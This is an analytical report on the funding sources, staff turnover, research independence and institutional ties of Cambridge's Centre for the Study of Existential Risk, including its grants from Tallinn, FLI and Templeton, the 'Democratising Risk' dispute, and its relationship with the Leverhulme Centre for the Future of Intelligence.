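In the 2021 round Tallinn also gave $37,000 for a collaboration between CSER and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a US charity that helps university research groups with services and purchases. The charity received the money, so it was not part of CSER's own budget.

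Tallinn gave more to an offshoot of the centre than to the centre itself. Cambridge students, mentored by CSER researchers, had set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of British legislators. Tallinn's recommended grants to the group were $80,000 in late 2019 and $171,000 in early 2021, compared with $20,000 and $145,000 for CSER. Other charities handled the group's money, so it does not belong in CSER's total. The grants suggest that Tallinn liked the centre's policy work but was willing to fund it elsewhere.

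By 2024, Tallinn's money was going to AI:FAR, the joint programme with CFI. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $280,000 for AI:FAR, with the University of Cambridge as the recipient, and nothing for CSER. The round had a main group of recommenders and two specialist groups, one for fairness and one for freedom. The main group recommended nothing for AI:FAR, the fairness group recommended $233,000, and a calculated average of all the recommenders' views added $47,000.

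AI:FAR's grant was about 1.5% of the $19 million that SFF recommended that year. In 2025 the total rose to $34.3 million, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes neither CSER nor AI:FAR. Tallinn was still willing to fund university groups, since the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, at Oxford, received a recommendation of $311,000. Ó hÉigeartaigh, AI:FAR's programme director, was one of the 2025 recommenders, so the programme may not have applied.

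SFF held more rounds between 2020 and 2023, and Tallinn can also give outside the SFF process. The $215,000 that these lists show for CSER is therefore a minimum. SFF also warned that some recommended grants might never be completed.

### FLI's million dollars

The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) lists a recommended grant of $1,000,000 for CSER. The institute published the entry on 5 July 2023, the month in which Matthew Connelly became director, but its description does not make clear whether the grant funded his appointment.

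FLI wrote that its support "over the last year" had allowed CSER "to fund a full five-year position for its next Director". It added that the centre could not have recruited a director, or one of Connelly's calibre, without this help. FLI did not say that this support was the $1 million. It could also have been an earlier gift for the director's post, followed by a new grant for general purposes. The rest of the entry does not clarify this, as it covers only CSER's activities in 2022: 24 publications, a conference, about a dozen academic visitors and advice to governments.

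The million dollars probably paid for the post. FLI put the statement in its summary of this grant, which it may have published well after making the grant. CSER advertised the job in autumn 2022 with five years of funding, so it must have had the money, or a promise of it, by then. The amount is also about right. At the July 2023 exchange rate, $1 million was worth about £790,000, or £158,000 a year for five years. If the University treated it as a gift and added its 30% charge, about £121,000 a year would have remained for a director's salary, pension and other employment costs.

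Connelly left after twenty months at most. If CSER had spent the grant evenly over its term, about two-thirds of it, or about $670,000, would have remained. Neither FLI nor CSER seems to have said what happened to any unspent money.

If FLI had given the money for a director, the University would have needed FLI's agreement to spend the rest on something else, unless the original terms allowed other uses. FLI might have let CSER keep the balance for Connelly's successor, or it might have been paying in instalments and stopped. The University offered the next director a one-year term, which is weak evidence that CSER could not freely spend all the remaining money.

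FLI is not fully independent of Tallinn. He was one of its founders, and Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) names FLI and Tallinn as the two funders of that round. FLI made its own decision to support CSER, but if Tallinn lost confidence in the centre, FLI might well hear about it.

### Small donors, public funders and grants to other groups

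Anyone can give to CSER by card or direct debit through the University of Cambridge's page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, which refers larger donors to the head of fundraising for arts and humanities. The centre's *Support us* page lets donors choose to fund workshops and reports, visiting experts and travel, public events, or researchers' salaries. The centre thanks its benefactors "amongst others", so its list of supporters is incomplete. Neither the centre nor the University gives a total for small gifts.

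CSER's published news rarely mentions public research funders. In its reports of late 2018, spring 2019 and February 2020, the centre credited none of its new posts to a research council. It may have had such grants at other times. If it had few, it also received little of the overhead money that research councils pay.

Several grants are easily mistaken for CSER's. The largest is the Leverhulme Trust's £10 million, which established CFI. In the same 2021 round that brought CSER $145,000, Tallinn gave $1 million to the research group of David Krueger, a machine learning specialist at Cambridge. Both grants went through Cambridge in America. In 2024, while Connelly was directing CSER, SFF recommended $27,000 for his History Lab, but the recipient was Columbia University.

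Open Philanthropy, a large US funder with roots in effective altruism, recommended £661,720 for the Existential Risk Alliance, now called ERA, which runs a fellowship in Cambridge for students who research existential risk. ERA is separate from CSER, as is the student-led Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative. The Long-Term Future Fund, another effective altruist funder, recommended $10,000 for Jake Coble to do research alongside SJ Beard of CSER (*August 2019*, 2019), but did not end up paying for it.

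### How much came from the largest funders?

The ledger below leaves out grants to separate organizations, except two that directly supported joint work with CSER. SFF and FLI published recommended amounts, which may differ from what they paid. Amounts are in dollars, as the funders announced them.

| Funder | Amount | Date or period | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWCF | $2,744,668 | October 2015 to September 2018 | Managing Extreme Technological Risk | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
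| Schmidt Sciences | Not published | By late 2018 | Extreme risks from chronic disease | CSER |
| Centre for Endowment Asset Management | Not published | By spring 2019 | Part of the cost of Quigley's work | CSER |
| SFF | $50,000 | Late 2019 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Tallinn | $20,000 | Late 2019 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| TWCF | $1,606,435 | December 2019 to November 2022 | A Science of Global Risk | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
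| Not named | Not published | By February 2020, to August 2024 | Up to four researchers | CSER |
| Not named | Not published | By February 2020 | Types of general AI and their risks | CSER |
| Tallinn | $145,000 | First half of 2021 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Tallinn | $37,000 | First half of 2021 | Collaboration with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which received the money | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
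| FLI | $1,000,000 | Published July 2023 | Probably the director's post | Future of Life Institute |
| Tallinn | $280,000 | 2024 | AI:FAR, which CSER shares with CFI | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

Grants to CSER itself with a published amount total $5,566,103. TWCF gave 78% of this, FLI 18%, and Tallinn and SFF together 4%. Including the Berkeley collaboration and all of AI:FAR's grant raises the total to about $5.9 million, lowers TWCF's share to 74%, and raises Tallinn and SFF's to 9%. In both counts, these three sources, with Tallinn and SFF treated as one, supplied all the money with a published amount.

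This estimate depends heavily on the missing grants. If the grant that ran until August 2024 was worth $1 million, TWCF's share of the money paid to CSER would fall from 78% to 66%. A few more grants of that size would bring it below half.

The size of the staff suggests that there were more grants. CSER had about 30 staff in 2021. At £50,000 each they would have cost £1.5 million a year, though some may have worked part-time or been on another centre's payroll. One year of the second Templeton grant plus Tallinn's two 2021 grants comes to roughly £520,000, and the Templeton money alone would have covered about a quarter of the wage bill. This estimate is crude, but it is probably a better guide to the centre's dependence on Templeton in 2021 than the 78% figure.

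The University's own contribution is missing too. At its average rate for overheads, it may have contributed more to the centre than any single donor.

No funder appears to have announced a research project at CSER on the scale of the second Templeton project since that project ended in November 2022. The large gifts since then, one from FLI and one from Carl Feinberg to endow a professorship, have mainly funded senior posts. They help the centre keep experienced leaders, but it still needs funding for the researchers who work with them.

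## What has reliance on short grants and a few donors meant for staff and independence?

No published source documents a donor changing a research result at CSER. The effect of short grants on jobs is easier to see. In January 2025 the centre still employed only two of the eight researchers who, in August 2016, had joined or were about to join. Short grants can also affect independence, because a researcher whose job ends with a grant has reason to worry about what the next donor will think, even if no donor has asked for anything.

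### How a grant becomes a set of jobs

CSER divided its first Templeton project into subprojects and advertised a post for each. *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, an advertisement from October 2015, sought someone to study how to evaluate extreme technological risks, including the limits of cost-benefit analysis and the moral claims of future generations, under Partha Dasgupta's guidance. The job was due to start in January 2016 and was funded until 30 September 2018 "in the first instance", so the centre could promise 33 months at most. A later start would mean a shorter job, because the grant determined the end date.

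In the more open hiring round that spring, the centre had recruited Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science who came from Google, Yang Liu, a decision theorist from Columbia, and Bonnie Wintle, who had worked on biosecurity and forecasting. The Templeton posts were narrower. In CSER's *New positions and recent hires at the Centre for the Study*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said the centre now had "specific positions that we need to fill". One was for a project manager, who would work with the postdoctoral researchers and senior academics to raise money, so people on short contracts were expected to help find the grants that might extend those contracts. Ó hÉigeartaigh also described Huw Price as "50% funded" as academic director, so the centre was apparently also paying for half of a professor's time.

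By August 2016 CSER had committed all its grant money. Avin, the first of the new researchers, had arrived less than a year earlier. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the centre's funding would end in September 2018 "without further developments", and made winning money for later years the main long-term goal, ahead of further growth. The centre would still take people who brought their own funding, and was supporting one application for a Marie Curie fellowship, a European award for individual researchers, to work on nuclear disarmament. Such fellowships cost a centre little, though the applicant bears the risk of failure.

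Researchers spend the last part of a contract looking for their next job as well as doing their current one. The University usually alerts the head of department about six months before a contract ends, which here would have been March 2018. Academic appointments can take most of a year, so a cautious researcher would have started looking in 2017, barely halfway through a 33-month job.

Avin, Liu, SJ Beard and Catherine Rhodes, all members of the 2016 team, were still at the centre in late 2019. In early 2020 CSER reported a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a Cambridge charity that supports research at the University. The grant, together with matching money from philanthropists and foundations and some renewed grants, would pay for the centre's research from 2019 to 2024. CSER did not say which grant would fund the four researchers it was then recruiting, but the August 2024 end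 date for their posts fits this one.

Those four could expect about four years of work. Clarissa Rios Rojas joined the second Templeton project in March 2020, 33 months before that grant ended. The job advertised in 2015 was also for 33 months. One longer grant probably improved job security more than several extra short ones would have.

### Who stayed and who left

CSER's own pages are the best guide to its staff, because other University pages can be out of date. CSaP, for example, lists Luke Kemp and John Burden as current researchers, although CSER had moved both to its alumni list by January 2025. The 2020 group below is the 18 people mentioned in CSER's February 2020 report whom CSER later listed as current or former staff. The last row covers only part of the alphabet, so it is a rough sample.

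| Earlier group | People compared | Later list | Still on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in post or about to start, August 2016 | 8 | CSER, January 2025 | 2: Avin and Beard |
| Researchers and managers, February 2020 | 18 | CSER, January 2025 | 5: Avin, Beard, Haydn Belfield, Lara Mani and Lalitha Sundaram |
| CSER staff with surnames from A to C, January 2025 | 11 | Institute for Technology and Humanity, 2026 | 2: Avin and Rachel Burgess |

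The first two rows are less bad than they look, because research posts of this kind are temporary by design. A postdoctoral researcher who leaves for a lectureship after three or four years has had a successful time at the centre. Those who stayed had usually been promoted or moved to another role at a similar level. Beard was a researcher, then academic programme manager, then a senior research associate. Mani came for the second Templeton project and was a senior research associate two years after it ended. Rios Rojas and Catherine Richards, also hired for that project, had both left by then.

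The third row is more surprising, since it covers less than two years. Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* includes staff of all three centres in the Institute, yet nine of the 11 people on CSER's earlier list are missing. The nine are Matthew Connelly, four managers or administrators (including the deputy director and the centre's coordinator), and four others, including Beard. Avin, now an assistant research professor, is therefore probably the last of the 2016 researchers still at the centre. Some of the nine may have moved elsewhere in Cambridge, and the page may omit others by mistake. But if most of them have left, CSER lost much of its institutional memory at about the time it changed director.

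The centre had also shrunk, from about 30 staff in 2021 to 18 listed full-time staff in January 2025, including Burgess, who managed the whole Institute. Eleven of the 18 worked mainly on research or research projects. The comparison is imperfect because the 2021 figure may have included part-time staff. The second Templeton grant and the grant for the four researchers had both ended by January 2025, so lack of money is a likely cause of the decline, although CSER did not publish an explanation.

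No source gives the end of a grant as the reason a particular researcher left. Burden, for instance, joined in 2020 on a grant for research on general AI, rose to senior research associate and had left by January 2025. He may have run out of funding or taken a better job. A departure does not necessarily mean that funding had run out. CSER announced in April 2024 that Alexandru Marcoci had won money from Open Philanthropy for work on testing AI agents, but by the following January he too was among the alumni.

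CSER's alumni list gives people's former jobs but seldom their new ones, so it doesn't show how many went to other universities, governments, policy institutes or AI companies. Among the known moves, Connelly returned to Columbia, and Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed at Cambridge to direct AI:FAR. Amritha Jayanti, a visitor at CSER in the summer of 2019, wrote a report on autonomous weapons with Avin and then got a position at Harvard's Belfer Center, which studies international security.

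In January 2025, CSER listed 20 of its 29 alumni as research affiliates. This lets the centre draw on their knowledge without paying their salaries, but it cannot rely on an affiliate with a full-time job elsewhere to supervise students or finish a project.

CSER also gained people through a new lab. Charlotte Hammer, an affiliate who studies infectious disease, became an assistant professor at CSER in January 2025 and founded the IDEA Lab, whose members include a research associate, a physician-scientist and several research students. An assistant professor with such a group can keep a line of research going while its junior members come and go, whereas the older Templeton projects depended more on the people whose contracts were ending.

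### Funders and the choice of subjects

Funding has affected which subjects CSER studied. In 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the first successful grants had leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, partly because of the centre's leadership and its early opportunities. The team reflected this, with Liu working on decision theory, Beard on population ethics, Adrian Currie on the culture of science and Julius Weitzdörfer on disaster law. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted later grants to pay for more scientists and technologists.

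Every funder that chooses between proposals, including a public research council, influences what researchers study, and there is nothing improper in that. It would be different if donors influenced the conclusions, or if researchers avoided some conclusions to please them. A CSER researcher co-wrote the best-known argument that the field of existential risk is vulnerable to this.

### The argument of "Democratising Risk"

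Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticized the ideas on which much research on existential risk rests. Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at CSER. They called the dominant view the "techno-utopian approach" and identified three beliefs behind it:

- transhumanism, which values the exploration of enhanced or "posthuman" forms of life;
- total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest possible sum of well-being, and so favours a future with enormous numbers of happy beings;
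- strong longtermism, the view that effects on the very distant future should often decide what people do now.

These beliefs matter because they affect what counts as a catastrophe. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom originally defined existential catastrophe to include a permanent failure by humanity to reach technological maturity. Many people would not regard it as a disaster if humanity lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress, but Cremer and Kemp pointed out that Bostrom's definition would count this as an existential catastrophe.

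Building on this, Cremer and Kemp argued that billionaires and millionaires provide an unusually large share of the field's funding and often hold advisory positions. The techno-utopian outlook resembles ideas popular in Silicon Valley, where several of these donors made their fortunes, and seems to appeal to important funders. Because researchers in the field advise governments and international bodies, a small and unrepresentative group could help decide which risks everybody else should take. Cremer and Kemp proposed a more diverse field and more democratic ways of choosing policies.

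They described a process in which donors support researchers whose ideas they find convincing, those researchers train and recruit others, and people with different views go elsewhere. They did not accuse a donor of altering a finding, and the process could work without anyone behaving badly. It is plausible, and would be hard to detect by looking for instructions from donors.

However, the paper provides little evidence about CSER. A note on the origin of the field's money mentions that Jaan Tallinn co-founded the centre and that Elon Musk sat on its advisory board (he was no longer on it by January 2025). Most of the large sums in the note went to other organizations, including $55 million from Open Philanthropy to establish the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in the United States. The note does not mention Templeton, CSER's largest published funder. When the paper came out,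 Tallinn and SFF accounted for only about 5% of the centre's published grants. Undisclosed gifts could raise that share, but CSER was probably less dependent on technology fortunes than the field as a whole.

### The warnings about funding

Cremer described how the paper came about in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website much used by researchers and donors in the field. According to *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, more than 20 people reviewed the paper, about half chosen because they were likely to be sceptical, and the published text was version 28. Cremer wrote that some reviewers had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending important funders. She also wrote that senior scholars had said in private that criticizing central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy,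 and that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the disagreement.

Cremer's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) described the warnings more starkly, reporting that some people thought the institutions where the two worked "might vanish". She had also received about a dozen private messages of thanks, one from somebody who had been afraid to criticize the movement in public.

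Cremer did not name the people who gave the warnings, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them worked at CSER. The original post said that she and Kemp did not know whether the concerns about funders were warranted. In the discussion below it, they added that they had asked for evidence and found the answers unconvincing, and that dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. They complained less about the funders than about people who had influence over junior researchers' jobs and acted as though donors would retaliate.

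At a centre that depends on grants, a principal investigator's beliefs about a donor's views may matter more than the views themselves when the investigator decides whether to support a paper or include a colleague in the next application. A researcher with 18 months left on a contract is in a poor position to find out whether those beliefs are correct.

### How colleagues and funders replied

The funders' replies were quick and mostly friendly. A commenter from Open Philanthropy was glad that the paper had appeared and wrote that whoever had given the warning did not speak for the organization. The head of EA Funds, which distributes money from donors in the effective altruism movement, expressed interest in funding critiques of popular ideas. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, offered to pay for critical work or find others who would. These public assurances make it harder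 for a senior colleague to claim that a funder forbids criticism, although such assurances are easy to give.

Other readers thought the paper itself was weak. A commenter called Rubi complained that it tried to cover too much and ignored well-known counterarguments, especially the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer answered that critics were demanding a standard they did not apply to more orthodox work. She also reported that Ó hÉigeartaigh had called the paper polemical. By her account, he had advised the pair to concentrate on one section and also to compare the dominant approach with its alternatives, suggestions she thought conflicted.

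Ó hÉigeartaigh replied briefly while on leave, mainly to deny being Rubi. He had not read the published version and imagined it was much better than the draft he had seen. This was harsh criticism from a senior colleague at Kemp's centre, but nothing in the exchange suggests that Ó hÉigeartaigh raised funding or tried to stop publication.

The commenters also disagreed about what donors may reasonably do. One side argued that funding should not depend on agreement with the funder. The other replied that an animal rights charity can surely prefer applicants who care about animals, and that no one is entitled to money for poor work. Both points are reasonable, but people still find it hard to tell a bad argument from one they dislike. More independent funders would help, because a researcher rejected by one donor may simply have annoyed that donor, while a proposal that ten donors reject for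 separate reasons is probably weak.

### What happened to the critics and their centre

The available record contains little sign of retaliation. Kemp had left the staff by January 2025, three years after the paper appeared, but he remained a research affiliate, and no source connects his departure with the paper. In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its million-dollar grant to CSER, although Cremer and Kemp had used that institute as their first example of billionaires' influence on the field. Open Philanthropy's 2024 award to Marcoci is weaker evidence against retaliation, because he had not written the critique and his project was on a different subject.

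Tallinn's last known general grant to CSER came in early 2021, before the paper. His gifts had been irregular even before that, and in 2024 his money went to AI:FAR, so the lack of later general grants may not have been a response to the paper. Perhaps he was more interested in AI than in the rest of the centre's work. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have had a direct grant to CSER in 2021 that it could have withdrawn.

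CSER's researchers had also criticized the field before 2021. A new paper included in the centre's February 2020 report examined methods for estimating the probability of existential catastrophe. It concluded that researchers in the field often relied on poor applications of those methods even when better ones existed. Avin led another project, which classified disasters by the critical systems they would damage and how they could spread. Cremer and Kemp cited this classification as one of the few alternatives to the dominant approach, but noted that other researchers seldom used it.

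The centre's internal seminars also suggest some variety of opinion. In October 2019 Belfield gave colleagues an introduction to effective altruism, which they probably would not have needed if they had all belonged to the movement. A week later Beard led a discussion on how the centre should approach politics and power.

All this shows that CSER staff could publish work that some donors might dislike, but not how many decided against it. A paper abandoned because a supervisor was worried leaves no public trace, and the most cautious people are the least likely to complain. Cremer's account is therefore valuable, even though it concerns one paper and relies on anonymous conversations. It shows that experienced researchers in the field feared donors' reactions enough to oppose publication, although the later record suggests that they exaggerated the danger.

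### Tallinn's several roles

Tallinn, a founder, donor and adviser of CSER, was also an early investor in Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. CSER studies how governments should regulate such companies, so someone with influence at the centre could gain or lose money from the policies its researchers recommend.

This is a conflict of interest, but a limited one, because his known gifts are small and the advisory board does not control the budget. It matters most for AI:FAR, which works directly on AI policy. His ties to the Future of Life Institute may slightly extend his influence.

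It is unclear which policies would benefit his investment. Light regulation would save Anthropic money, but strict safety rules might hurt its competitors more. In March 2024 CSER's news page featured an article titled "To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute". Controls on compute, the computing power that AI developers need, would affect Anthropic as well as its rivals. One article cannot prove that the centre is independent, but this one does not look like work designed to protect an investor.

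More disclosure would be an easy improvement. In its list of people, CSER identifies Tallinn as a co-founder and board member but does not mention his investments. A reader of its work on AI policy would need to know about them already or look them up to judge whether they matter.

### The University's safeguards

Most of the University's safeguards apply when money arrives. A committee on benefactions considers large or contentious gifts before Cambridge accepts them. Peer review of grant proposals also lets people outside the centre question the proposed work.

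These rules can keep out a disreputable donor or an improper condition. They are less useful against the problem Cremer described, in which colleagues guess at what a donor wants when the donor has made no demand. English law also protects academics from losing their jobs for expressing unpopular opinions. This protection is weakest near the end of a fixed-term contract, when the centre may have no money for a renewal and a donor can turn down the next proposal without giving a reason.

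## How is the centre tied to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence?

CFI grew out of a grant proposal developed at CSER and its host, CRASSH. The proposal won £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. That was about $15 million at the time, more than two and a half times all the funding announced for CSER itself since 2015. The two centres have shared a director, researchers and a research programme. CSER's general work on AI governance has partly moved to CFI, mainly because Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led it, moved there. CSER still hires people to study AI, at least where AI could worsen another danger.

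### How a CSER proposal became a separate centre

The Leverhulme Trust announced a competition for new research centres in December 2014, and each university could lead only one bid. Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a research administrator's account, describes how academics at one university put forward ten proposals, and a panel from several faculties had to choose between subjects with little in common. Cambridge must also have settled on a single bid, but it does not seem to have published how many other proposals the AI bid beat.

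Ó hÉigeartaigh and Huw Price developed that proposal in the year CSER was hiring its first researchers. The University of Cambridge (2015) announced the result on 3 December, naming Price as director and Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering, as deputy. Price said that a four-university plan could not have succeeded without CRASSH. The partners outside Cambridge were Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

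Neither Price nor Ó hÉigeartaigh appears to have explained publicly why they proposed a new centre instead of expanding CSER. The competition's rules were probably the main reason. According to Fundermental, the Trust wanted a new centre with no equivalent anywhere in the world. CSER had existed since 2012, so a request to expand it would have made a weak application.

The rules for a later round support the same conclusion. The University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round* told applicants that a centre should not duplicate existing work on a similar scale, and that its name should begin "Leverhulme Centre for". The Trust may have tightened its rules after CFI's round, but the first four winners, named in Leverhulme Trust (2016), all had titles of that form. The three besides CFI, at Dundee, Liverpool and Sheffield, were for forensic science, the design of new materials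 and climate change.

CFI took up CSER's leaders' time in a year when CSER also had to recruit a team and find its next grant. CSER did not lose £10 million to CFI, because the Trust would probably not have given CSER that money.

### One centre for all extreme risks, another for all of AI

CSER studies the worst outcomes of many dangers, whereas CFI studies a single technology, AI, including its benefits and lesser harms. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) described the long-term safety of AI as core to the new centre. He said its remit was broader than that of CSER's work on AI, which concentrated on catastrophe and on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). His example of a nearer-term problem was lethal autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets and could kill many people unlawfully without threatening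 humanity's survival.

The boundary between the two centres' research was never strict. CFI opened in October 2016, and Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* lists some of its first projects. One was on regulating autonomous weapons, and three years later Shahar Avin and a visitor, Amritha Jayanti, were writing about such weapons at CSER. Another was on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, which was one of the concerns that led Price and Jaan Tallinn to found CSER. Other early projects, on kinds of intelligence and on whether an AI system could be a person, had less to do with extreme risk.

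In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Price later counted ten projects, including work on fairness in machine learning, AI and democracy, and the stories people tell about intelligent machines. Each had an academic leader, and most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher.

CFI has since moved further from CSER's subject. Its *About the project* lists consciousness, feminist approaches to AI, and injustices that AI makes worse among the centre's interests, alongside automated warfare and geopolitics. Researchers on several of these topics would have little reason to work with CSER. The two centres now overlap mostly in one programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR).

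### Shared directors, premises and staff

In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), CSER promised that the new centre would stand alone but collaborate "extensively" with it. Price was the most obvious link, as academic director of both. In 2015 CSER had apparently been paying for half his time. He then took on the second centre, which had more money and three outside partners, while still holding a chair in philosophy. He must have had less time for CSER, though no published record shows how he divided his time.

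The two centres had separate day-to-day management. The first hire Ó hÉigeartaigh planned for CFI was an executive director, to start in October 2016. Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former British diplomat, took the job. XPRIZE's *Stephen Cave* describes him as executive director, overseeing researchers in five programmes. Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed at CSER as its executive director and, according to CSaP, led its major research projects until 2020. He was its acting director from 2021 to 2023, covering most of the period between Catherine Rhodes and Matthew Connelly.

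Ó hÉigeartaigh is now formally based at CFI. The University of Cambridge's *Sean O hEigeartaigh* lists CFI as his department and describes him as a co-founder. He probably moved between July 2023, when Connelly succeeded him, and January 2025, when CSER listed him among its alumni. In 2015 he and Bostrom also set up the Strategic AI Research Centre, an Oxford–Cambridge collaboration funded by the Future of Life Institute.

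There is less evidence for shared premises than for shared people. CSER was based in CRASSH, which also supported CFI, but that does not prove the two centres used the same offices. Both now belong to the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute's *Stephen Cave* and its page for Rachel Adams, CFI's executive director, both give its address as 16 Mill Lane.

### AI:FAR: one programme, two centres

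AI: Futures and Responsibility describes itself as a collaboration between CFI and CSER. Its staff try to anticipate how AI could have extreme or lasting effects on society, look for ways to reduce the risks, and work with governments and companies to put those ideas into practice. Ó hÉigeartaigh directs it.

The AI: Futures and Responsibility programme was active by 2020, and its early work drew on both centres. The table lists people named in the programme's *Research themes* and the posts they are known to have held at about that time.

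| Person | Work for AI:FAR around 2020 | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Ethics of AI in the pandemic; measuring progress in AI | CSER, as co-director |
| Jess Whittlestone | Ethics of AI in the pandemic; warning signs of major advances | CFI |
| Shahar Avin | Links between AI methods and safety problems; ways to check developers' claims | CSER |
| Haydn Belfield | Ways to check developers' claims | CSER |
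| Lalitha Sundaram | Ethics of AI in the pandemic | CSER |
| Alexa Hagerty | Workshops on responsible AI with people from industry | AI:FAR; centre not stated |

Four of the six were at CSER, so in 2020 AI:FAR was at least as much CSER's programme as CFI's. It also collaborated outside Cambridge. Whittlestone wrote the paper on warning signs with Carla Zoe Cremer, who was then at Oxford and co-wrote *Democratising Risk* the next year. The paper on warning signs won a best-paper prize at a workshop that Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to organize.

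A later project, the Global Politics of AI Project, was even harder to assign to one centre. CFI's profile of Ó hÉigeartaigh includes it, and it belongs both to AI:FAR and to a CFI programme on narratives and justice. Kerry McInerney and Belfield chair it, and because Belfield was still on CSER's staff list in January 2025, CSER could fairly claim part of it too.

#### Who paid

AI:FAR's largest known grant is the $280,000 that Tallinn gave through SFF in 2024. The grant's published entry does not mention either centre. If a researcher cost £50,000 a year and the University added its usual 30% charge, the grant would have paid for about three researchers for a year.

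That one grant was larger than all the general support CSER itself is known to have received through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF's full list shows three such grants to CSER, totalling $235,000, including one of $40,000 from the third quarter of 2019. Tallinn's separate $20,000 from late 2019, which is not on that list, would bring the total to $255,000. The list shows nothing for CSER after the first half of 2021, and nothing for AI:FAR in 2025 or 2026. Tallinn seems to have preferred the AI programme to the wider centre, but he did not fund it steadily.

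Smaller sums went to particular people and projects. Nesta, a British foundation that supports innovation, funded Hagerty's project on public attitudes to software that is said to recognize emotions. In 2024 Tallinn gave $16,000 to Belfield personally, to top up a scholarship for research on how countries could jointly govern dangerous technologies. Some of CFI's Leverhulme money may also have paid for AI:FAR staff, but CFI does not appear to have published a breakdown.

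#### Who gets the credit

Outsiders often credit joint work to one centre. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) reported a grant of $6,917 for a research assistant to help Whittlestone and Avin with their work "at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk", although Whittlestone had held a post at CFI since at least early 2019. In April 2025, a speaker listing for an AI conference in Singapore gave Ó hÉigeartaigh's title as director of CSER, a month after S. M. Amadae took that job. The biography in the same listing correctly described AI:FAR as a joint programme.

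These slips do little harm, and people at both centres gain when a shared paper does well, but the slips make the centres hard to compare. Anyone who added up the two publication lists would count some work twice, and a donor who admired CSER's record on AI might not realize that some of the people who produced it worked at CFI.

### How far CSER's AI work has moved

CSER intended to keep working on AI after CFI opened. When Ó hÉigeartaigh announced the new centre, he wrote that CSER would hire an AI policy researcher in spring 2016. John Burden and Alexandru Marcoci later worked on AI at CSER.

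Both had left CSER's staff by January 2025, as had Ó hÉigeartaigh. Belfield was no longer on the Institute's list by 2026, so Avin is probably the only remaining AI researcher from CSER's first years.

The records support a move to CFI for only one of the people who left CSER, Ó hÉigeartaigh. The others may have gone elsewhere. CSER might well have lost them even without CFI, because their contracts were short and AI researchers were in demand. CFI mattered more as a place where Ó hÉigeartaigh could continue the same programme after Connelly's appointment.

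CSER has kept at least one part of the subject. In May 2025 it advertised for a researcher on how AI might affect biosecurity through accident or misuse. Amadae's interest in how machine learning affects the control of nuclear weapons is similar, because in both cases AI makes an older danger worse. AI: Futures and Responsibility now concentrates on powerful general-purpose AI systems and the companies that build them. This division of labour is sensible because CSER has people who know about pathogens and nuclear weapons, and CFI has a larger group who know about AI.

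The arrangement has a drawback, though. Donors' interest in AI has grown enormously since 2015, but CSER now has a weaker claim on their money than it had when Ó hÉigeartaigh ran its AI research. On the other hand, CSER has had colleagues whose salaries it did not pay, and it has been freer to spend its own grants on subjects with fewer rich supporters. If it had tried to do everything CFI does, AI would probably have crowded out its work on volcanoes, food supply and the loss of species.

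### One long grant and several short ones

The Leverhulme grant averaged £1 million a year. CSER's largest grant, its first from Templeton, came to roughly £600,000 a year at the exchange rate when it began. CFI had to share its money with partners at three other universities, so the difference in annual income at Cambridge may have been modest. CFI's main advantage was the length of its funding. It opened in October 2016 with core funding for ten years, while CSER's staff had expected that August that their own funding would end in just over two years.

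Ó hÉigeartaigh saw this as a step towards making AI safety a field in which talented people "can be expected to have lasting careers". He expected about ten postdoctoral posts across the partner universities, with most research jobs starting in April 2017. Spending four months on hiring made little difference to CFI because its grant ran for ten years. Under CSER's first Templeton grant, a researcher who started four months late would have lost about an eighth of a 33-month job.

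A centre with a long grant may still hire researchers on short contracts. In 2025, the University of Cambridge advertised a twelve-month post at CFI, *Research Assistant (Part Time, Fixed Term)*, for between a fifth and half of full-time hours. The money came from Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation that funds a joint project with the University of Bonn. CSER's biosecurity post that year was also for twelve months, but full-time. Two advertisements are a small sample, but by then junior researchers at the two centres seem to have faced similar insecurity.

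CFI's steadier funding shows more clearly in its leadership. Its known directors since 2016 have been Price, Cave and Adams, and Cave has been among its leaders for almost the whole period. CSER changed its leader four times between 2019 and 2025. Funding is not the only possible reason for the difference, since Cave may simply have liked the job, but until about late 2023 CFI's main grant had more than three years left to run.

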